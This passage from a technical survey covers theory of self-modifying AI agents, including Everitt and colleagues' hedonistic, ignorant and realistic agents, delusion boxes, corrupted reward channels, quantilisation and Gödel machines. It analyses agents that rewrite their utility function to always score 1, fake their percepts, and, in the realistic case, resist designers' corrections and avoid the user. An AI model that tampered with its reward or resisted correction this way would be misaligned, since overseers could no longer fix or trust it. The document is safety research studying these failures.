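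*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when the argument fails. In its first model, each action $a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})$ combines an action on the world, $\check a_t$, with the agent's policy for the next step, $\pi_{t+1}$. In the second, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, instead of its next policy, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. An agent that reinstalls its current policy or utility function makes no modification.

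The agent can install only policies that have names, such as computer programs. It could not choose among all possible policies, because each policy is itself a rule for choosing policies, so the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. A policy responds to the whole history, so an agent that changes its behaviour through ordinary learning is still following the same policy and has not rewritten itself.

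A utility function here gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is the special case where the number is the latest reward. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's actual performance by its expected discounted utility under its original function, $u_1$, given the edits it will really make.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action at step $t$. Write $x_k$ for the record of world actions and percepts up to step $k$. Then the three values are

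$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{now}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(x_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{now}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(x_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(x_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Under $\mathbb E_{\text{now}}$, the agent expects its current policy to choose every later action, even if it installs a different one. Under $\mathbb E_{\text{real}}$, it expects each action to come from the policy it has at that step. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$, while the other two agents use their current one, $u_t$.

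The running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its designer wants it to look for good moves. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

Let $\gamma=0.99$, and suppose careful play earns 0.5 per step on average and careless play earns 0.1. The agent can attach the command to any move. After the edit, all moves have equal value under the new function, so assume the agent plays carelessly.

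| Agent | Value of making the edit | Value of leaving the function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 50 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | about 10 | 50 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit and then only has to make sure nobody changes its utility function back. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the edit because it expects to keep playing careful chess either way. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would play badly after the edit, judges this a loss by its current utility function, and does not make the edit.

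### What each agent does

Everitt and colleagues prove that, after any history, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to keep installing a utility function that always returns 1. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy is worth exactly that. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its edited self will act, because it also uses the edited self's scores. Everitt and colleagues worry most that such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, but they leave open whether it would instead be indifferent to a shutdown.

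The ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step. It expects its present policy to choose all later actions in both cases, and neither the percepts nor the utilities depend on the edit. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore install any successor, including one that performs as badly as possible. Wyeth's robot makes the same kind of mistake in the irradiated rooms. Everitt and colleagues expect agents built on a dualistic picture of the world to be ignorant in this sense.

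A designer can also deliberately make an agent plan as though changes to its reward function would not affect its later behaviour, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes. Such an agent expects to keep pursuing its current goal whatever happens, so it lacks the reason Omohundro gives for protecting its reward function. In one example, it collects diamonds as intended, without avoiding its user or altering its own reward settings. Because the agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function, it does not resist them, but it also takes no care over them.

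The theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. Let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the realistic value, by the original utility function $u_1$, of taking action $a$ after history $h$. If the original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for this value, then at every step $t$, whatever the agent has observed,

$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the history that the agent's successive policies have produced. The current policy's choice is as good, by the original standard, as the original policy's choice would have been.

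The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step $t$ chooses optimally by the original standard, and consider a successor that would choose worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than installing $\pi_1$. Since the agent chooses optimally and could install $\pi_1$ instead, it does not install this successor. The next policy therefore also chooses optimally, and the same argument applies at each later step.

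Hibbard showed that one optimal policy never modifies itself, but he had to assume that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and show that every optimal policy makes at most harmless changes. This is more useful for safety because a designer wants to rule out harmful changes under every optimal policy. They also note that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, so it does not distinguish the safe design from an unsafe one. A realistic agent may still replace its code with a faster version that makes equally good choices. The designer does not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

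The theorem is arguably built into the definition of realistic value. Realistic value is the expected utility by the original function, so an agent that maximises it will do well by that function, and Everitt and colleagues call this "nearly tautological". The theorem is still useful because comparing this agent with the other two shows what Omohundro's argument requires. The agent must foresee how its edits will affect its behaviour and judge the results by its current utility function, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will do either.

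The guarantee also covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may act terribly after a history that should never occur. Everitt and colleagues reply that this should never affect what the agent does, which is true in their model, where the chosen action always takes place. If a fault can replace the chosen action with another, as in Wyeth's model of the robot, the agent can reach a situation that its successor was never required to handle well.

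### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs and all utility functions are modification-independent, meaning that they depend on percepts and actions in the world but not on the agent's edits to itself. Two of Omohundro's exceptions violate this assumption. A utility function that refers to itself depends on edits directly, and a taste for revenge deters an opponent only because the opponent reacts to it. His storage exception cannot arise either, because the model puts no limit on memory. The assumption is hard for an embedded agent to satisfy, since others may read its code, as the interviewer does in Demski and Garrabrant's story of the security guard.

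The model also assumes that the agent knows what every edit will do. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its policy as new code would. The theorem does not cover a rover that has not learned that rocks can do this, and they call learning the consequences of self-modification an important next step. Their model also assumes that no one else can edit the agent. It lets the agent install any named policy at any time, which is more power than a real machine would have. This assumption is cautious, because an agent that refrains from harmful edits when every edit is available will also refrain when few are.

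The theorem does not rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's percepts but not its utility function.

The agent also has to be a perfect optimiser. A real agent would judge edits on limited evidence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how an edit that improves results on that evidence can also widen the range of policies the agent may reach, so much that the conditions for reliable learning from data no longer hold.

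### The costs of a stable goal

Preserving a goal is desirable only if the goal is a good one. Everitt and colleagues admit that if the designers got $u_1$ wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist the correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting certain goals into ones under which the agent accepts updates.

The same reasoning threatens value learning, in which an agent starts with a provisional utility function and revises it as it learns what people want. A realistic agent judges the future by the provisional function, so it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Some designs avoid this. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each of them given the history. As Hibbard points out, the weighted average

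$$u'(h)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

is itself a single utility function that never changes. What the agent learns alters the weights inside $u'$ but leaves $u'$ as it was, so preserving $u'$ does not require the agent to stop learning.

A realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying actions at random usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wrongly believes the ten is worthless would see exploration as a waste. If it could edit itself, it would have a reason to remove exploration, even though only exploration could show it the mistake.

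Some designers would rather let goals change slowly than hold them fixed. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes extra goals that steer a system's revisions towards either a stable set of goals or gradual change. One of its tools is the contraction mapping theorem. If a revision rule always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to the same end point from anywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that the end point is good, and designers still have to show that a real system's revisions meet the theorem's condition.

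### Agents that make small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that whether an almost perfect agent almost keeps its goals depends on the kind of imperfection. The paper uses the model of Everitt and colleagues and measures the loss at step $t$ as the value still attainable from that step on, minus the value the agent will actually attain. It does not discount this loss back to the start. Since each step is worth at most 1, the loss cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

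An agent is an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if the expected value of its choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. If a self-modifying agent is an $\varepsilon$-optimiser at the start, its expected loss at step $t$ is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, and this cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 229 steps. It passes 1 around step 459 and reaches 100, the largest possible loss, after about 917 steps. Heavier discounting speeds this up. With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible loss is 10, and the bound reaches it at about step 67.

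Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but are wrong about something. The agent's utility function may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ for any history, its beliefs may be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any set of next percepts, or its discount factor $\gamma$ may be smaller than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

| Source of error | Bound on the loss | With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ |
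|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\,1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 2 |
| Beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | about 99.5 |
| Discounting | roughly $(2(\gamma^*)^{n}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, with $n=-1/\log_2\gamma$ | about 867 out of 1,000 if $\gamma^*=0.999$ |

The last three bounds do not grow with time. A perfect optimiser with mistaken knowledge judges policies by a fixed, slightly wrong standard. By the theorem on realistic agents, every successor it installs is optimal by that same standard, so its error does not grow as it modifies itself. The bound for utility has a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

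A constant loss can still be large. To show this for errors in beliefs, Tětek and colleagues construct a world with a trap, a bad percept that ends all future utility. One action is safe, and the other carries a 2 per cent risk of the bad percept at each step. The agent thinks both carry a 1 per cent risk, so it sees no reason to prefer the safe action, even though its probabilities are never off by more than 0.01. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of the attainable value. The error does not have to be systematic. In a similar world where chance decides the direction of each error, the expected loss is still at least 11 out of 100. Random errors in the utility function can cause a loss of 0.5.

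The discounting bound comes from a choice between being rich early and being rich late. In the formula, $n$ is the number of steps over which the agent's weights halve, about 69 when $\gamma=0.99$. Compare earning 1 per step for the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards with earning nothing for 69 steps and 1 per step for ever. The agent values both at about 50. With the correct factor of 0.999, they are worth about 67 and 933, so an agent that picks the first loses about 867. (The published approximation lacks the minus sign in $n$, which would give a loss even when the two discount factors agree.)

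When an agent has several of these faults at once, the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds. Tětek and colleagues show that for $\gamma\ge 1/2$ some agent comes within a factor of 8 of this combined bound.

### How much the worst case matters

The exponential bound describes the worst agent that meets the definition, and Tětek and colleagues construct one that nearly reaches it. The agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each policy installs the next. The first 917 policies take the good action, and every later one takes the bad action. Measured from the start, the loss from everything after step 917 is $100\times0.99^{917}$, just under 0.01, so the first policy qualifies as an $\varepsilon$-optimiser.

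The definition permits such a chain, but nothing in the model makes an agent tend towards it. Tětek and colleagues say that their results do not imply that every such agent will do this badly. They study the worst case because a formal guarantee has to cover it, and they show that near-perfect choice at the start guarantees nothing about the distant future. Estimating how fast a typical agent would drift would require a model of how errors are distributed, which they leave for later work.

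The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the first percept takes some rare value with probability 0.0001. An $\varepsilon$-optimiser may install a successor that handles every other percept perfectly but fails completely after this one, because the expected loss is only 0.0099. If the rare percept occurs, the agent loses almost everything by its second step.

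Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot modify itself, whose loss they put at $\varepsilon$ at every step. That holds if its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after every history. But a fixed policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal only at the start could also take the good action 917 times and the bad one ever after. Everitt and colleagues prove that every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that never modifies itself, behaves the same in the world and has the same value. The exponential growth therefore comes from discounting combined with requiring near-optimality only at the start. Self-modification is dangerous here because the agent can discard the decision procedure that was keeping its later errors small.

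If every successor had to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal at the moment it acts, the loss would stay at $\varepsilon$. But the agent checking this may itself be the product of earlier edits. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still classes these theorems as conditional results and recommends standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew its own error rate would edit itself more cautiously, but point out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

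Whether the late losses matter also depends on the reason for discounting. Discounted to the agent's first step, the total loss is never more than $\varepsilon$, so the late losses don't matter to someone who really cares as little about the distant future as the discounting implies. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount for convenience, for instance because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Those designers do care about what happens after step 917, but the agent's objective gives those later steps almost no weight.

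Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is still dualistic, with self-modification as a special kind of action. They say it is unclear, and perhaps undefinable, what counts as self-modification for an embedded agent, because no clear boundary separates it from its environment. Such an agent might change itself by manipulating its operator or exploiting a hardware fault. They suggest that even these limited means could add up to almost unlimited self-modification over a long time. A real agent's ability to modify itself would then be closer to what the model assumes, but the model also assumes that self-modification has no effect on the world, and an agent that manipulates its operator changes the operator as well as itself.

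## When the agent can alter its reward signal, or the environment can alter the agent

An agent that protects its utility function can still feed that function false information by corrupting its reward signal, as the chess agent would by making the chess program report false wins. The environment can also corrupt the agent, as when radiation or an intruder rewrites the agent's memory or code. Theorists mostly model these two problems separately.

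### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its percepts before they reach it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model it by splitting each action into two parts. One part acts on the world. The other is a small program $d_t$ that the box applies to the world's real output $o^e_t$, so the agent observes $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

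Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents, all built like AIXI but with different things to maximise. The reinforcement learner programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, and it does not have to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

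$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 gives in by the time it is two-thirds sure.

A goal-seeking agent earns its utility once, when its observations show that it has met the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It can program the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that takes three steps and meeting the goal without the box takes ten, the box is worth trying whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, sets the box to show something predictable.

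Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a display it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. They offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment. The agent resists the box only because it wants nothing except information, so it is little help to a designer who wants diamonds collected.

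Hibbard proposed an agent that infers a model of the environment from its history and computes utility from that model, not from its observations. A box that shows imaginary diamonds adds no diamonds to the modelled world, so the agent gains nothing by using it. Hibbard says this will not work in arbitrary environments but should work for agents designed to act in the physical world. Errors in the model also become errors in the utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* says he shows the method working only in specific cases.

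### Regret when observed rewards may be false

Reward signals also go wrong without any deliberate tampering. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, which scored well while it lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat all such cases with one model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process:

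$$\mu=\langle \mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal R,T,\dot R,C\rangle,\qquad \hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The states, actions and rewards form finite sets $\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal R$, with rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. In state $s$, the true reward is $\dot R(s)$, and the corruption $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes, $\hat R(s)$. Suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

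The benchmark for regret is the best policy for someone who knows $\mu$, including its corruption, and both sides of the comparison count only true reward. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a whole class $\mathcal M$ of these processes. If the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, then for any policy $\pi$, starting state and time,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi').$$

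This is a no-free-lunch theorem: no policy can do more than halve the regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same thing. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it can only do better in one by doing worse in the other. With two states, worth 0 and 1 in an unknown order, an agent that picks one by coin toss loses 1/2 per step on average, and learning cannot improve on that in the worst case. The robot in the shower has the same problem, because the reward reading for baking cakes might be corrupt and the one for the shower might be correct.

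Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. They restore a connection by assuming that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also make the task easy by assuming that the environment has no traps, that the agent can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states has a true reward below $\delta$.

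An agent that maximises observed reward can still fail, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. With $n$ risky states, at least two of which may be corrupt, some classes that meet all these assumptions give both agents a worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step. After exploring, each agent settles on a favourite state, but in another world with identical observations, that state's true reward is only $1/n$ and some other state's is 1. For the second agent, this argument requires beliefs that leave it with a single favourite, as almost all beliefs do. Treating rewards as evidence is therefore not enough if the agent has no way to check the evidence.

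### Checking rewards from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it never sees anything that contradicts a corrupt reading. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about another state's reward. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen how much reward it should get for showering.

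"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, when at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. If at most two states are corrupt, for example, five reports are enough because at least three of them are true, so the majority must be right. The agent that maximises expected true reward then has sublinear regret if the environment has no traps.

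Careful human evaluations in the lab could meet this condition. Stories could too, because they can describe any situation and can be told almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because an action mostly gives information about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the only useful evidence comes from the corrupt state itself, and the agent stays there forever.

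### Choosing at random among the good states

Without such cross-checks, an agent can protect itself by optimising less hard. Quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the choice of the best-looking option with a random choice among the good-looking ones. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. With $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, its regret per step in the long run is at most

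$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\Big)^2 .$$

With 200 risky states, at most two of them corrupt, and no safe states, the threshold is 0.9. By assumption, at least 20 states are really worth 0.9 or more, and at most two corrupt states can be mixed in with them. The agent therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of picking a state worth at least 0.9, which gives an average reward of at least 0.81 and a regret of at most 0.19. Under the same assumptions, the two agents that settle on one preferred state can have a regret of 0.995.

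Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. The agent has to choose randomly among states, not actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, an agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser picks each state half the time. The bound averages over that choice. A quantiliser that picks a corrupt state stays there, and in the example this can happen about one time in eleven.

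Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles gave 0.1. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.01. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward, but its true reward was 0.77.

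With one goal tile, the same quantiliser earned 0.05, while one with a threshold of 0.2 earned 0.38. Both thresholds allow the same two tiles, and choosing between them with equal probability would earn about 0.45, so the shortfall presumably comes from how the program implements quantilisation. The theorem does not cover these grids, because most of their tiles give very little reward.

Everitt and colleagues propose a more general quantiliser for environments where an agent can't earn high rewards by staying in one state, but its bound is often weak and they call it unsuitable for practical use. All their results assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. A delusion box can violate both assumptions, and they leave that case open.

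### Judging plans by the current reward function

The agent may also be able to rewrite its reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing Gödel machines, programs that can change any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, as the ignorant and realistic agents do with their utility functions. Installing a function that gives higher rewards then no longer raises the agent's total, which removes one motive for tampering.

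*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can flip its reward settings by standing on them, and visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The realistic agent judges by its current reward function and foresees how later changes will affect its behaviour, so it leaves the settings alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

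That agent no longer has a motive to inflate its reward, but it now has one to prevent correction. Other motives to change the reward function appear when the model's assumptions fail. If other agents can read the reward function, changing it might persuade them to cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful about the world, the agent has a reason to make the change.

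Judging by the current function also doesn't protect the function's input. An agent that wants diamonds in the goal area could leave the function untouched and hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

Another approach is to have the agent treat the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent then cannot change its target. If the feedback does not directly affect the world or the reward, and carries information only about the intended reward, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but it could include interrogating the user by force. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, and the usual assumption that the user is roughly rational does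 not hold for feedback the agent has tampered with.

The agent can avoid that specification by predicting what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and waiting there. It then optimises the predicted function. This works if the agent has learned how the user makes updates and the user would behave the same way in the imagined case. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

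### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's code, which an external device still runs infinitely fast. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can now lose reward if its code is changed, because the box gives the full reward only while the agent's program is there to operate it. In a simple case, the environment can replace the agent only with a program that sets every reward to zero. The best policy is then the same as for a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict, because using the box stops them from observing the real environment, which they need to do to detect threats.

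A survival agent's caution can also become permanent. If the agent comes to believe that an action deletes its code for one step, it may never try that action again, so it would not find out if the action became harmless.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the external device as well. The environment is a machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent, and the ordinary running of that machine carries out whatever computing the agent does. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step $t$. The best agent is

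$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big].$$

Here $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits, $\rho$ gives the probability of each next tape content given the earlier ones, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step because AIXI chooses at every step, but this one has only one, at the start, when the programmers choose the initial bits. After that, the environment can change the agent's size, contents and location.

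Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so a good initial patch needs some way to avoid them. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent a step, a patch whose heart has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step is worth about 0.5, and one with a 99.9 per cent chance is worth about 0.91.

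When the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can match the long-run performance of every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step to an agent with that code and 1 to any other agent. In that environment, regret measured against the best agent that could have been put there instead grows by 1 at every step, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses.

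The formula supports Wyeth and Hutter's objection that the model assumes too little to be useful. Given $\rho$, it ranks initial programs, but it doesn't describe what the good ones have in common, and no theorem shows that they learn. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. They also admit that the model may be a step backwards for specialised AI, since it hides the loop of action and observation. Their stated aim was to write an equation for what AI designers are trying to build. The objection doesn't undermine that aim, but it does count against using the equation to derive guarantees.

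Orseau and Ring say their approach avoids the problem of an agent reasoning about itself, because it just picks the program with the highest value. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a reply by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They agree that the model fits the real world better than the traditional one, but show that if a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment, its reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever.

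### Corruption through side channels

Wyeth's forum posts keep AIXI's loop of actions and percepts but add a corruption function $f$, which may replace the agent's chosen action with another, depending on what has happened so far. This function represents a side channel, an influence that bypasses the agent's official inputs and outputs, like the radiation that makes the clean-up robot misbehave.

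One of Wyeth's repairs, developed with Hutter, is hardened AIXI. At every step, it recomputes which actions it would have chosen given its percepts so far, and uses those in place of the actions that actually occurred. If the robot can see its own arm, any mismatch between choice and movement then looks like a regularity in the world, such as that choosing left in a particular room sometimes moves the arm right. The robot can learn that rule and avoid the room.

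Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Its hypotheses can include agents like itself because it uses a reflective oracle, a device that gives consistent answers about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. It plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. If the environment, the policy and the fault are all computable with the oracle, and the fault always leaves every action some fixed minimum chance of occurring, then the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the true values and its choices become nearly optimal.

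Those values describe the action that actually takes place. If a fault always swaps two actions, self-reflective AIXI still selects the one with the higher value but performs the other, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to compensate.

Predicting one's own actions has another drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. An agent that plans all its later actions jumps in and swims, but one that only predicts them may stay ashore because it predicts that it might sink, and so never learn otherwise, much as an agent in the five-and-ten problem never tries the ten. Wyeth sees a trade-off, since an agent that simply trusts its own plans cannot allow for faults in carrying them out.

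Wyeth also stated a theorem that an agent would be close to optimal if it were sufficiently confident that it would keep acting by the same rule. According to a later note on the post, the proof fails because the agent may undervalue actions it does not expect to take, and the theorem is probably false as stated.

### What has to stay uncorrupted

The mirror-world argument applies to more than rewards. If all of an agent's information could be false in a consistent way, the agent could not use that information to tell whether it was false. Each positive result therefore depends on the assumption that some source is free from corruption.

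| Result | What has to stay uncorrupted |
|---|---|
| Learning the true reward by cross-checking | A safe state, or most of the states that report on each reward |
| Regret bound for the quantiliser | All but a few states, and the agent's knowledge of where it is |
| Safe use of the current reward function | The function itself and the information it receives |
| Learning from an imagined safe policy | The agent's knowledge of how the user would make updates |
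| Hardened AIXI's response to faults | The percepts, and the reasoning that recomputes past choices |

Designers have to secure these sources themselves, because the agent cannot verify them from its own data. A human mentor whom the agent can ask but cannot manipulate is another possible source. "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" allows anything inside the universe to be corrupted, and it gives no guarantee that the agent will learn.

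## Deciding whether to accept a change to oneself: proofs and statistical tests

The theorem on realistic agents assumes that an agent knows what every edit to itself will do. A real agent has to find this out, and can either look for a proof that the edit is an improvement or run the edited version on data and compare scores. A proof guarantees the improvement if its axioms are true, but an agent that requires proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself. Testing avoids that difficulty but gives weaker assurance, because the test data may not resemble what the agent meets later.

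### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two subroutines. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which deals with the world. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the cost of computation, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical choice is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

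$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\,s,Env\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state at time $t$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution that the axioms allow. The program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

The searcher runs many small programs that build proofs line by line. They can add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's memory. Each one may also propose a replacement program, and then tries to prove a target theorem about it:

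$$u\big(s(t_1)\text{ with the switch on}\big)\;>\;u\big(s(t_1)\text{ with the switch off}\big).$$

If the switch is on, the machine runs the replacement at time $t_1$; otherwise it keeps running its present code. Once the machine has such a proof, it checks that $t_1$ has not passed, waits until then and hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

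In a simple example from Schmidhuber, the machine's initial solver has a very long set-up phase that yields no reward, although pressing a lever would yield some. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine must prove this before it rewrites itself. The search continues while the machine waits, so the value of waiting already accounts for every replacement the search would find later. If a much better replacement would turn up in an hour, and waiting for it were worth more than switching now, the claim that switching now has higher utility would be false, and a machine with true axioms could not prove it.

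In this theorem, "globally optimal" means only that a rewrite is better than what this particular searcher would otherwise have done, so the result need not be the best program for the job. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in the system, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods, for instance from a wrong axiom about the environment, so the machine could make a harmful change based on a valid proof.

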